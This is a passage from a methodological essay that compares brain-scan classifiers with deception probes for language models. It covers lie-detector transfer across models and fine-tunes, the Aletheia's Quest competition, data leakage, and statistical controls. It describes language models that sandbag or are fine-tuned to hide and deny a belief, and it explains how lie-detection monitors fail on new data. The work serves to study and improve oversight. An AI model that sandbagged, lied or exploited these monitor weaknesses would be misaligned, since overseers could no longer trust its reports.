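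ComBat, a method that geneticists developed for combining batches of measurements, addresses this by modelling the site and the disease together:

value = average + effects of age, sex and diagnosis + site shift + site scale × remainder

ComBat removes each site's shift and scale and keeps the rest. In the example, values are 0.20 higher at A than at B for both patients and healthy people, so ComBat attributes the 0.20 to the site and leaves the gap of 0.10 between patients and healthy people intact. At small sites, where a single edge's shift is hard to estimate, ComBat pulls each estimate towards the average shift of that site's other edges.

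However, ComBat can't separate differences between scanners from unrecorded differences between the people scanned on them. If the patients and volunteers at A are both older and the researchers didn't record age, ComBat will remove the effects of age along with those of the scanner.

Scanning the same people at several sites solves this problem, because any consistent difference between their scans must come from the equipment or procedure. Yamashita and colleagues (2019) sent nine healthy people to 12 sites for *Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites*. They found that differences between scanners and between the people each site recruited each affected connectivity at least as much as psychiatric disorders did. Their correction reduced the scanner differences by only 29%.

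All these methods need data from the site they correct. Nielsen and colleagues adjusted each person's predicted edges using the average of everyone else at that site, which is impossible for the first patient at a new clinic. Waiting for more patients may not help. If the first 50 all have autism, subtracting their average would make them look like a typical mix of patients and healthy people, and the classifier would label about half of them healthy. ComBat could avoid that only if someone supplied the diagnoses, which the clinic is trying to find out. The clinic would have to scan some local people whose diagnosis is known, or rescan volunteers who have already been scanned elsewhere.

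### What counts as a site in a language model

Unlike a brain classifier, which can be used at a new hospital, a probe can't simply be moved from one model to another. Gemma-3-27B has 5,376 activations per token in its residual stream and Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192. Even when two models have the same width, activations at the same position have no shared meaning. Researchers therefore usually fit a new probe for each model, as *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) does for the four models in Liars' Bench.

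Recording activations within a single model adds no noise, but the source of the text can affect them, just as a scanner affects the measured connection between two brain regions. The "site" can be the dataset, the format of the conversation, the fine-tune (a version of the model with further training) or whoever wrote the text.

The clearest case involves which model wrote the text. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested sandbagging detectors that use text embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing a passage's content and style. The detectors caught 89% of deceptive texts when the honest and deceptive texts came from a mixture of models, but 2% when both kinds came from the same model.

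The detector had learned which model wrote each text. Lin and colleagues confirmed this by showing that detectors could separate one model's honest texts from another's with high accuracy. The equivalent check for a disease classifier would be whether it can separate healthy people scanned at two different hospitals. Another method, based on whether a model is consistent across contexts, caught 67% of sandbagging with a false alarm rate of 5%, so there was evidence of sandbagging that the first detector had missed.

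These detectors read embeddings, so the collapse to 2% is weak evidence of how much an activation probe's performance would drop. But activation probes can also learn to detect who wrote the text. If a probe is trained on scripted lies and the model's own honest answers, authorship matches honesty in its training data. Al Zami and colleagues cite evidence that probes also do worse when trained on text the model didn't write.

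In some experiments the link is perfect, so no correction can help. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) uses a game in which a model has a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and give a rival the opposite. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the correct answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be detecting either the true bit or the answer the model is about to give. With rivals, a probe that detects the answer would get the true bit backwards and have an AUROC below 0.5. Adding labelled conversations with rivals to the training data rules out that mistake, though many different directions would still fit the data.

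Conversation format affects how well a probe transfers, even when the lie stays the same. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that probes for truth transferred well between short conversations that ended with a lie, but poorly to longer ones in which the lie came earlier. Adding the same fixed phrase to the end of every conversation improved transfer considerably. This is like giving every hospital the same scanning protocol, but it is much easier with a language model because researchers can rerun old conversations with the phrase added.

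### Fine-tunes as new sites

Fine-tuning a model changes its weights, so it is more like switching to a new scanner than testing on a new dataset is. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four detectors on 31 models that lied because of their prompts, and all four did better on more capable models. They then tested the detectors on 13 model organisms trained to hold a hidden belief and deny it. Every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on these.

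Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning still performed well, with a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.82. This judge had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had used the same reasoning to verify what the models believed.

We can't attribute the whole drop to the changed weights, because the organisms also told a different kind of lie. New kinds of lie can cause a drop even without a change in weights. Anthropic reports that AUROC fell from 0.95 to between 0.70 and 0.75 when fine-tuned detectors were tested on them.

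Al Zami and colleagues tried something close to recalibrating for a new scanner. They built a detector for a fine-tuned Llama that denies knowing the user's gender, combining their knowledge direction with a direction based on role-play. The detector had an AUROC of 0.802 when they built it on the original Llama and applied it to the fine-tuned model, and 0.841 when they rebuilt it on the fine-tuned model.

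The rebuilt knowledge direction alone scored 0.861 there. It scored 0.629 when the original Llama read the same transcripts, so the result depended largely on the fine-tuned model's state, not just on the text. But some random directions reached 0.824, and on Mistral's version of the same fine-tune the knowledge direction scored only 0.440. Recalibration therefore doesn't make a direction work in another model if it doesn't represent the same thing there.

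Transfer matters for training as well as for monitoring. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used a lie detector during training to send suspicious answers to more careful reviewers. Undetected deception fell from 34% in a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% in one with 405 billion. However, the method was brittle when the detector's training data didn't cover the data used to train the model.

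### Choosing directions that transfer

A probe may fail on a new dataset because the activations no longer contain the relevant information, or because the probe learned the wrong part of it. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) found evidence for the second explanation in Llama-3.1-8B.

Researchers trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on three other datasets, two about insider trading and one about sandbagging. They also computed the training data's top 100 principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. New probes trained on each test dataset, using only those components, had AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.95. The components therefore contained information useful for detecting deception in the test datasets, but the original probe had mostly failed to use it.

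Next, they built up a smaller set of components one at a time, always adding the one that most improved performance on labelled examples from the test dataset. The probe's weights still came only from the role-play data. With about 14 components, it did nearly as well on the harder datasets as probes trained on them directly:

| AUROC on the new dataset | All activations | Components chosen by a language model | Components chosen with labelled examples |
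|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that conceal insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

On the third dataset, the ordinary probe already reached 0.874, which left little to improve.

Like site correction, choosing components with labelled examples has the drawback of requiring data from the new source. The middle column shows results for a method that doesn't need this data. For each component, a language model was given the examples with the highest and lowest values, described what separated them and rated how well that contrast would carry over to other situations. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components with the highest rating in two separate runs. This recovered 78% of the possible gain on the insider trading reports but only 25% on sandbagging.

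The components with the largest weights in the original probe transferred no better than the full set of activations, so keeping only those components would not improve a probe's performance in new settings. The study covers one small model and one source of training data, so it shows that a transferable set of directions can exist, but not that developers can reliably find one.

### Aletheia's Quest

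In July 2026, the Aletheia's Quest competition tested lie detectors in much the same way as the blind autism challenge had tested classifiers. Under the plan in Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), nine independent teams would create the datasets, and the organisers would rank detectors by their average AUROC on datasets that no contestant had seen. A statement counted as a lie if the model believed it to be false.

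Thirty teams signed up and 19 entered, according to EleutherAI, a research organisation that led the public leaderboard for most of the month. The suspect models were Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 Super, with 27 to 120 billion parameters, and fine-tuned versions of them. In the black-box track, a detector could read the conversation, ask the suspect further questions and query a trusted judge model, the smaller Qwen 3.5 9B. In the white-box track, it could also use the suspect's activations and output probabilities.

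The public leaderboard used two datasets, Iris and Notus. The organisers' own baseline methods, and EleutherAI's final entries, had these AUROCs:

| Dataset and suspect | Judge reads the text | Unrelated questions | Self-evaluation | Mean probe | Follow-up probe | "DYL" probe | EleutherAI, black-box | EleutherAI, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, Nemotron | 0.970 | 0.530 | 0.511 | 0.475 | 0.479 | 0.491 | 0.976 | 0.987 |
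| Iris, Qwen | 0.964 | 0.445 | 0.497 | 0.950 | 0.989 | 0.854 | 0.967 | 0.992 |
| Iris, Gemma | 0.949 | 0.786 | 0.500 | 0.812 | 0.753 | 0.338 | 0.956 | 0.983 |
| Notus, Nemotron | 0.611 | 0.511 | 0.482 | 0.548 | 0.507 | 0.507 | 0.923 | 0.905 |
| Notus, Qwen | 0.526 | 0.639 | 0.617 | 0.617 | 0.480 | 0.495 | 0.872 | 0.932 |
| Notus, Gemma | 0.530 | 0.494 | 0.472 | 0.464 | 0.583 | 0.705 | 0.859 | 0.871 |
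| Mean | 0.758 | 0.567 | 0.513 | 0.644 | 0.632 | 0.565 | 0.926 | 0.945 |

The three baseline probes' performance depended heavily on the source of the data. On Qwen, the follow-up probe was almost perfect on Iris and slightly worse than chance on Notus. On Nemotron, all three were close to chance on both datasets. The "DYL" probe, apparently the Did-You-Lie method that Cooney and colleagues introduced, gave Gemma's honest answers higher lie scores than its lies on Iris but did fairly well on Notus. The judge, which reads text, also did worse on Notus, where its score fell to between 0.53 and 0.61 from about 0.96 on Iris.

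### Why reading the text worked so well

EleutherAI improved the judge by dividing its work into steps:

1. The judge answers the user's question without seeing the suspect's reply.
2. It rewrites the reply as a plain list of factual claims, with no hedging or persona.
3. It decides whether the reply is honest or deceptive.
4. It decides again with the two options in reverse order, to cancel any preference for the first.

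For the white-box entry, the team also showed the suspect model its own conversation, framed as an audit of another model, asked whether the final reply was accurate and honest, and measured how strongly the suspect favored "no" over "yes". The team weighted this score and the judge's equally. It used a linear probe only for conversations that involved tools and contained no claims the judge could check. These additions raised the mean AUROC from 0.926 to 0.945 but lowered the AUROC on one of the six combinations, Nemotron on Notus.

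The white-box label can also be misleading. Team JSR's *Aletheia's Quest white-box probe* is a linear probe on the activations of the trusted judge as it processes the conversation. It never uses the suspect's activations, so its only information about the suspect comes from the text.

On the last day, a team called SAIN overtook EleutherAI with AUROCs of roughly 0.97 in the white-box track and 0.95 in the black-box track. SAIN used extensive prompting and a small fine-tune, and its method needed just one pass through the model. The gap between its two entries was again only about 0.02.

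The gap may be small partly because most of the lies concerned facts that a judge could check. But EleutherAI found that judges could sometimes detect a lie even when the reply contained no evidence. The team collected 60 trivia questions that Gemma always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, then paired every question with the same scripted denial of knowledge. Three judges separated false denials from true ones with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76.

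They seem to have done so by assuming that Gemma knew what they knew. Checking only whether Qwen 3.5 9B could answer each question gave an AUROC of about 0.82. After the team accounted for what the judge knew, the remaining difference was indistinguishable from chance.

This is a useful baseline for white-box detectors. Al Zami and colleagues' knowledge direction did about as well on identical denials by Llama and Mistral, though the questions were different, so the results aren't directly comparable. A good score on identical replies doesn't prove that a detector is picking up the suspect's own knowledge, because it may be responding to how hard the question is. A researcher could check this by testing whether another model's ability to answer the same questions predicts the labels equally well.

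EleutherAI's own probes transferred badly. The team trained more than ten kinds, and many looked promising on the development data but fell to chance on the leaderboard. It later tested five of them on a larger collection of deception datasets. Each worked very well on some datasets but ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies on at least one.

### The private test

The final ranking used ten datasets that the contestants had not seen. Al Zami and colleagues, who did not take part, later tested their own detectors on the eight they could access and recalculated the 30 published entries' averages for those eight. The top white-box entry, which averaged 0.868, had the suspect model judge its own transcript, much as EleutherAI's entry had done for part of its score.

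The best public white-box score had been about 0.97. The two figures may come from different teams, so the gap between them isn't necessarily how far any one method's score fell. But Iris had been nearly solved from the start, and scores on it didn't predict performance on harder data well.

An ordinary probe, trained on paired instructions and read at the middle layer, averaged 0.784 and would have come fifth. Al Zami and colleagues also scored random directions on each dataset. The probe scored higher than 97.5% of these directions on only six of the eight datasets, and on four of those six it exceeded that threshold by 0.021 or less.

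Format had a large effect here too. Following the contest's starter kit, Al Zami and colleagues first left out the suspects' written reasoning. Their role-play direction averaged 0.705, enough for 11th place. With the reasoning included, the same direction averaged 0.799 and would have come third.

On seven of the eight datasets, the best white-box entry had an AUROC of at least 0.865. The eighth dataset came from Blood on the Clocktower, a game in which players bluff about their secret roles. On that dataset, the best entry scored 0.610 and the ordinary probe scored 0.505.

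## Circular analysis, leakage and chance findings

The organisers of Aletheia's Quest ranked detectors on datasets that contestants had never seen, so nobody could tune a detector to them. Most studies have no such referee. The researchers choose the features, the settings and the test cases themselves, and a classifier can then look better than it is for four reasons:

- The researchers used the test data to choose features or settings, which is called circular analysis or double dipping.
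- The same case, or a close relative of it, appears in both the training and the test data.
- The input contains the answer.
- The researchers made so many comparisons that some succeeded by luck.

Leakage means that information about the test data or the answer reaches a classifier before anyone scores it. Even without leakage, researchers can get a positive result by chance if they make enough attempts.

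### Choosing on the test data

Suppose a researcher builds 100 classifiers that all guess at random, independently of one another, and tests each on the same 100 answers, half of them lies. The average score is 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, but the best of the 100 will score about 62%. With n test cases, the expected score of the winner is roughly:

best score = 50% + 2.5 × 50% / √n

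The largest of 100 random draws usually lies 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. None of these classifiers has learned anything from the test cases. The researcher creates the false result just by reporting the best-scoring classifier's score on the same test cases used to select it. With 10,000 test cases, that classifier would score only about 51%.

Choosing features this way does more damage when there are many to choose from, as there are in a brain scan. Even if none of the 12,720 edges between 160 regions is related to a disease, about three will correlate with the diagnosis at more than 0.5, positively or negatively, in a sample of 25 patients and 25 healthy people. If a researcher picks those edges using all 50 people and only then splits them into training and test sets, the edges will work on the test set too, because the test set was used to pick them. Jiang and colleagues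 avoided this by ranking edges within each training set, though they chose the number 17 by its score on held-out networks.

Neuroscientists began to take circular analysis seriously in 2009. Kriegeskorte and colleagues described it in a paper subtitled "the dangers of double dipping". Vul and colleagues' *Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience* criticised studies that searched the brain for voxels whose activity correlated strongly with a personality trait and then reported the average correlation in those voxels. That average has to be high, whatever the true correlations are, because it excludes voxels with low measured correlations.

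### What each leak is worth

Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, measured the damage by introducing leaks on purpose. They used resting scans from four large projects to predict age, attention problems and a score on a reasoning test. Their clean procedure selected the most useful 5% of edges within each training set. Performance is the correlation r between predicted and actual values. These are the results for one project, with 424 to 605 young people depending on the measure:

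| | Attention problems | Reasoning | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| r with no leak | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Change when everyone's data choose the edges | +0.47 | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Change when 20% of people appear twice | +0.28 | +0.14 | +0.04 |
| Change when relatives fall on both sides of the split | +0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Change when everyone's data fit the site correction | −0.01 to 0 | −0.01 to 0 | −0.01 to 0 |
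| Change when everyone's data fit the correction for other traits | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.02 |

Leaky edge selection inflates measured performance most when the real signal is weakest. It turned a complete failure to predict attention problems into a publishable r of 0.48, but hardly changed the prediction of age. Many edges really do vary with age, so selection without leakage already finds good ones. When a trait has no detectable signal, the only edges to select are those that correlate with it by chance.

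The leaky site correction barely changed prediction performance, probably because it uses the test participants' scans but not their scores. A leaky correction for other traits made predictions worse, so leakage can also hide a real effect.

Splitting relatives between training and test sets had little effect, partly because most participants had no relatives in the study. When Rosenblatt and colleagues restricted another project's data to 563 pairs of twins, splitting the pairs raised r by 0.02 to 0.04. Leaky edge selection had the least effect in the largest project, which included almost 8,000 children.

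Rosenblatt and colleagues cite one review that found leakage in 329 papers across 17 fields, and another that found 10 of 57 brain-imaging studies may have leaked information by simplifying the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets.

### An accuracy of 0.999

In October 2026, Ubaida, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, took apart a system for detecting autism that reported a balanced accuracy of 0.999. The system combined brain scans from ABIDE with two sets of screening questionnaires. By reading its code, they found five leaks:

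1. Anyone can calculate the questionnaire labels from the answers. A toddler counts as a case if the ten items add up to at least 4, and an adult if they add up to at least 7. This rule reproduces the label in all 1,758 records.
2. During training, the system kept whichever version of its neural network did best on the held-out site.
3. It fitted the weights for combining its models on the same people it then scored.
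4. Some of the "predicted probabilities" were random numbers generated from the diagnosis itself.
5. The site correction used scans from every site, including the held-out one.

Ubaida and colleagues closed the leaks in stages, using 871 people from 17 sites and holding out one site at a time:

| Stage | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| As published | 0.999 |
| Without the questionnaires | 0.637 |
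| With real model outputs and no selection on the held-out site | 0.557 |
| With combining weights fitted on other sites, and a better system reported | 0.646 |
| With the site correction fitted on the training sites only | 0.632 |

The questionnaires account for 0.362 of the 0.367 lost. The other leaks look small partly because of the order in which they were closed, since a system that already has the answers can gain nothing from further leaks. The system in the fourth row improved because the researchers also switched from reporting the neural network alone to reporting a combination of a simpler classifier and basic facts about each person, such as age and sex, not because they closed a leak. Fitting the combining weights on the people being scored raised that combination's AUROC from 0.682 to 0.697, so this leak added about 0.015.

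With every leak removed, the neural network had an AUROC of 0.648 and the simpler classifier, a support vector machine, had 0.679. The simpler classifier classified more people correctly, although the difference in AUROC could be due to chance. Both did somewhat better, at 0.706 and 0.738, when the researchers held out the three largest sites and tested on them only once. Those sites belong to the same archive, so this checks the procedure more than it tests the classifiers on a new population.

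The audit also helps to explain why having the same people in the training and test data is so damaging. The researchers trained a network on half the participants, then used its outputs to infer who had been in that half. These inferences scored 0.710, where 0.5 is chance, while the network's AUROC for autism was only 0.610, so the outputs were a better guide to who had been in the training data than to who had autism.

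The audit found a slightly larger effect from leakage through site correction than Rosenblatt and colleagues did. Using the held-out site's own scans in the correction raised AUROC by 0.031 for one type of classifier and made no real difference for the neural network. But the comparison left the new site uncorrected, so these figures partly measure the benefit of correction itself rather than leakage.

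### Four subtypes of depression

Drysdale, Grosenick and colleagues (2016), in *Resting-state connectivity biomarkers define neurophysiological subtypes of depression*, reported that people with depression fall into four groups with different patterns of connectivity. If so, a scan could help to choose a treatment. The analysis of 220 patients had three steps:

1. From more than 33,000 edges, keep the 178 or so that correlate best with answers to a 17-item depression questionnaire.
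2. Find the weighted sum of those edges that correlates most strongly with a weighted sum of the symptoms, then a second such pair. This method is called canonical correlation analysis.
3. Group patients by their scores on the two sums of edges.

The two correlations were 0.95 and 0.91, and the patients formed four clusters. Another 92 patients, whom the researchers had set aside, showed similar symptoms when sorted into the same clusters. The clusters also predicted which patients would respond to magnetic brain stimulation.

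Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, applied the procedure to 187 other people with depression, anxiety or both. They kept 150 of 37,675 edges and got correlations of 0.99 and 0.97, higher than the original ones. They then repeated the analysis in ten rounds, each time selecting edges and fitting weights on nine tenths of the people and testing on the rest. The correlations in the people held out for testing averaged 0.07 and −0.07.

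A correlation of 0.99 can arise by chance. Suppose each of 187 people is given a random score, and we predict it from 150 random edges. The best weighted sum of the edges will on average explain 150/186, or 81%, of the variance in those same people, which is a correlation of about 0.90. Canonical correlation analysis can produce an even higher correlation because it also chooses the combination of 17 symptoms that fits best, and here it started from edges that already correlated with the symptoms.

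The usual significance formula, which does not account for the selection of edges, gave P < 0.0001. Dinga and colleagues shuffled the symptoms among the patients 1,999 times and repeated the selection and fitting each time. About 64% of the shuffled datasets gave a first correlation at least as high as the real one.

The evidence for distinct clusters was also weak. Three clusters fitted best, but a clustering method always produces clusters. When the researchers drew random points from a single continuous distribution with no groups in it, the result was often just as good (P = 0.45 on the measure Drysdale and colleagues had used). Leaving out one patient also changed people's positions noticeably.

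This wasn't an exact replication, since many of the 187 had mild symptoms, 18% were in remission, and the symptom questionnaire was different. Grosenick, Shi and colleagues pointed to such differences in their reply, *Functional and Optogenetic Approaches to Discovering Stable Subtype-Specific Circuit Mechanisms in Depression* (2018), but also acknowledged that they had not originally tested whether the correlations were stable. They reanalysed their 220 patients with a penalty on large weights, which reduces overfitting. This raised the typical correlation in held-out patients from around 0 to 0.85, according to *Canonical correlation analysis for identifying biotypes of depression* (Mihalik, Adams and Huys, 2020).

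So the original method also failed on held-out patients in the original data, at least with that many edges. The improved method's results suggest a real relation between connectivity and symptoms, but Mihalik and colleagues note that this doesn't show the original two dimensions or four clusters were right. They also warn against reading too much into the failed replication. Without a penalty, shuffled data typically produce a correlation of about 0.99, so a real relation would be hard to detect.

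Dunlop, Grosenick and colleagues (2024), who include several of the original researchers, later tried again with 328 patients scanned at one site. In *Dimensional and Categorical Solutions to Parsing Depression Heterogeneity*, they concede that the earlier approach was prone to overfitting. They chose their settings on one part of the data and tested on another, and the first correlation fell from 0.91 in training to 0.49 in held-out patients. Three dimensions passed their tests, compared with two in the original study, and they again found four subtypes. Some of the patients came from the original study, so this isn't independent confirmation. Hannon, Jarukasemkit and colleagues (2025) still report no consensus in the field on subtypes.

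The held-out figure of 0.49 is about half the training figure but still well above zero. The original researchers could have found out much earlier which part of their result would hold up.

### The dead salmon

Even a study with no leaks can produce false findings if it makes many comparisons. In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues presented a brain scan of a dead Atlantic salmon. They had shown the fish photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. A standard analysis found a cluster of three "active" voxels along the midline of its brain.

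Stanford Law School's *What a dead salmon reminds us about fMRI analysis* quotes a post in which Bennett explained that the scan contained about 65,000 voxels. If each voxel has a one in a thousand chance of looking active when nothing is happening, about 65 of them will. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false positive at 5%, the threshold for each voxel would have to be 0.05 / 65,000, or less than one in a million. Many researchers resisted such corrections because they also hide weak but real effects, and Bennett suggested reporting results both with and without correction.

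### The same mistakes with language models

A researcher who trains a deception probe has to choose a layer, the tokens to read and the strength of the penalty on large weights. In a model with 80 layers, three choices of token and four penalties give 960 probes. Reporting the best of them inflates the score, though less than if the probes were independent, because those from neighbouring layers score similarly. Natarajan and colleagues' average AUROC of 0.797 is a published example of this inflation, since they chose the pair of instructions for each dataset by its score on that dataset. Some of the gain from choosing is probably real, because the best probe on one half of a dataset was also the best on the other half far more often than expected by chance.

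Brain researchers can rarely double their sample, but a language model can produce 10,000 more answers overnight. With that many test cases, luck adds very little to the score of the best-scoring method. Researchers studying a language model can also generate a new test set after making all their choices, so that it has no influence on them.

This works only if the new cases are really new. Researchers often produce thousands of prompts by filling in a few templates, such as "You are a sales assistant. Don't tell the customer about the fault in the ___." If a probe does well on one answer from a template, it will probably do well on the others. With m answers per template, and a correlation of ρ between the results of two answers from the same template, the effective number of test cases is:

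effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

Suppose 1,000 answers come from ten templates, 100 from each, and answers from the same template have a correlation (ρ) of 0.5. They are then equivalent to 1,000 / 50.5, or about 20, independent answers. The best of 100 useless probes would score roughly 77% on 20 independent answers.

A random split also puts every template in both the training and the test data, so a probe can succeed by recognising templates, much as a brain classifier can succeed by recognising people. The drop in the LieWaves classifier's accuracy on new people shows how large this effect might be. Deception probes run the same risk, but the size of the effect has not been measured for them. But since probes depend so heavily on the wording of their instructions, a test on new statements with the same two instructions would be easy to pass.

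More data doesn't help when the input reveals the label, as it does when every lie in a dataset follows an instruction to lie. Leaving the instruction out of the tokens that the probe reads doesn't solve this, because attention heads copy information from earlier tokens into later ones. The activations for "Paris" in a reply can carry traces of "deceptive" in the prompt, and more examples of the same kind would only train the probe to detect those traces more reliably.

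If a probe responds to instructions to lie, whether that counts as leakage depends on what the probe is claimed to detect. It does detect instructed lies, but it will miss lies that a model tells without being instructed to.

The wording of the answer can also reveal the label, as "I don't know" does in the Liars' Bench dataset of false denials. Ubaida and colleagues recommend routinely checking whether anyone could work out the label from the input by hand, which would catch such cases.

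Researchers often use another language model to judge which answers in each transcript are lies, which causes a less obvious version of the problem. Suppose the judge is right 90% of the time. A probe that reproduces the judge's labels, errors included, will score 100% against them, while a perfect lie detector will score only 90%. In a published case, Cooney and colleagues' best detector took as input the same reasoning they had used to verify the models' beliefs, so the detector and the verification relied on shared evidence.

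Testing many combinations can also produce chance findings. Ten detectors tested on seven datasets and four models give 280 results. If none of the detectors worked, about 14 of those results would still pass the usual 5% test for being better than chance. A paper that discussed only those 14 would be misleading, even if all 280 scores were calculated correctly.

A public leaderboard combines this with choosing a version by its score on the test data. A team that submits 100 versions and keeps the best has used the hidden labels to choose, even though it never saw them. Any leaderboard that allows many entries carries this risk. Scores fell on new data in the autism challenge and in Aletheia's Quest, which is consistent with this kind of selection, but new sites and harder lies could also explain the drop.

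### Findings in random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025, revised November 2026) looks for the equivalent of the dead salmon in research on neural networks. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so an analysis that finds a meaningful mechanism in one must be flawed. The paper cites such findings for most popular interpretability methods, including probes.

Its simplest demonstration uses BERT, an early language model from Google, with all the weights randomised. The researchers passed 300 film reviews through it and trained a probe to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and the probe did better than chance. Random weights still turn different words into different numbers, so "wonderful" and "dreadful" remain distinguishable, and the probe itself can learn which is which.

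The researchers therefore recommend comparing a probe with the same probe trained on random versions of the network, and not with guessing. They tried this on three tasks, with 100 random versions in each:

- For film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but none was significantly better than probes on the random networks. The later layers did show a rising trend.
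- For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers beat the random networks.
- For the latitude and longitude of places, the researchers used Pythia-160M and kept its trained word embeddings, the lists of numbers with which it represents each token at the start. Those alone explained about 45% of the variance. After passing through random layers, about 38% remained, and the trained model's final layers were clearly better than that.

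A poor result on this test means that the layer contains information the words already supplied, so the probe's success isn't evidence that the model worked anything out. That may not matter to someone who only wants to catch lies, because a detector that works is useful wherever its information comes from. It does matter for the claim that a white-box detector can find a belief that the text doesn't reveal. If a deception probe did as well on a random network as on the trained one, it would be reading the text indirectly.

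Al Zami and colleagues compared the chosen direction with random directions in the same trained model, which tests whether that direction is special. Using a random network instead tests whether training the model made any difference.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that several explanations can fit the same observations equally well, and that this is a deeper problem than missing baselines. In its smallest example, two parts of a network, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either is 1. A researcher who switches off B finds that A is enough to produce the right output, and one who switches off A finds the same for B. They can discover that the network uses both only by forcing each part to 1 while the input is 0.

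The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state exactly what they are trying to explain, report how much the answer varies with the data and settings, and list all the explanations that fit equally well. They would also test the result against networks or data in which the mechanism can't exist. The paper notes that this often takes little compute, since several such comparisons need no retraining. Not all of its suggestions suit every method, though. For example, randomly rotating the activations would reveal almost nothing about a newly fitted linear probe, because fitting can rotate the probe's weights to match.

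### Control tasks, permutation tests and splits by template

A control task checks whether a probe could have succeeded by memorising. Hewitt and Liang introduced the idea in 2019 for probes that identify parts of speech. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the probe to predict those labels. Because the labels are random, the probe can only learn them by memorising the label for each word. The more its accuracy on the real task exceeds its accuracy on the control task, the less of its success on the real task memorising can explain.

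For deception, the natural unit is the template. A researcher could assign each template to group A or group B at random, train a probe to predict the group and test it on new answers from the same templates. A high score would show that the probe can recognise templates, and that doing so would raise its score on a random split of the real data. It wouldn't prove that the original probe had relied on templates.

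A permutation test asks how well the same analysis would do if there were nothing to find:

1. Run the whole analysis, including the choice of layer, tokens and features, and record the final score.
2. Shuffle the labels and run the whole analysis again.
3. Repeat the second step B times.
4. Calculate p = (1 + number of shuffled runs that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

With 100 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. The researcher has to repeat every analysis choice in every run. If they pick the best layer before shuffling, that choice raises the real score but not the shuffled ones. This is why the two tests of the depression data disagreed so sharply. Mihalik and colleagues advise testing the score on held-out people, because overfitting can push the training score close to its maximum whether or not there is a real effect.

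If several answers share a template, the researcher has to shuffle the labels by template. Suppose 10,000 answers come from three honest templates and three deceptive ones. There are only 20 ways to label three of the six templates "deceptive". Swapping the two labels throughout leaves the probe's task unchanged, so each score occurs at least twice and p can't be lower than 2/20, or 0.10. The result therefore can't be significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, however many answers there are. With ten templates of each kind, there are 184,756 ways to assign the labels, and the minimum p falls to about 0.00001.

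A permutation test doesn't detect whether the input reveals the label. A probe that detects the instruction to lie will score higher than every run with shuffled labels, because the instruction predicts the label. Ruling this out requires test data that include lies told without the instruction or honest answers given despite it.

Splitting the data by template is the most direct protection against repeated cases. The researcher fits probes on some templates, chooses the layer and other settings on a second group, and scores the final probe once on a third. All versions of the same fact should also stay in one group. Ubaida and colleagues split their data by hospital in a similar way. For each held-out hospital, they used four of the other 16 to choose between four configurations, retrained the best one on all 16, and tested it once on the held-out hospital. The complete set of experiments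 took about an hour on one graphics processor, so computing time is a poor reason to skip this procedure.

Deciding what counts as one template takes judgment. If a language model writes 1,000 scenarios in response to a single request, they may have different characters and settings but share a plot, a tone and a way of hinting that someone should lie. It is safer to treat all 1,000 as one template and get the test scenarios from a different request or, better still, from different people.

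## Signals that accompany lying without being lying

Splitting the data by template or by hospital shows whether a classifier works on new cases, but not what it responds to. People who lie in an experiment are often also working harder, taking a risk or earning more money. A classifier that responds to any of these will score well when they coincide with lying, but it will misclassify honest people in the same circumstances as lying.

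A detector has discriminant validity if it responds only to what its designers meant it to measure. The idea comes from a 1959 paper by the psychologists Campbell and Fiske. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of a test for depression, which should not measure anxiety. If a test for one thing predicts the outcomes of another equally well, it probably lacks discriminant validity, although there is no principled threshold for how much overlap is too much.

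### From an active region to a mental process

An experimenter normally asks people to lie and records which brain regions become more active. Reverse inference goes the other way and concludes from an active region that the person is lying. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, pointed out that this isn't logically valid, because the same region may be active for another reason. It can still be evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its strength:

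P(lie | active) = P(active | lie) · P(lie) / [P(active | lie) · P(lie) + P(active | honest) · P(honest)]

Suppose half of all answers are lies and a brain region is active during 80% of the lies. If it is active during only 20% of honest answers, activity there raises the probability of a lie from 50% to 80%. If it is active during 60% of honest answers, the probability rises only to 57%. The usefulness of a reverse inference therefore depends mostly on how selective the region is, as Poldrack stressed.

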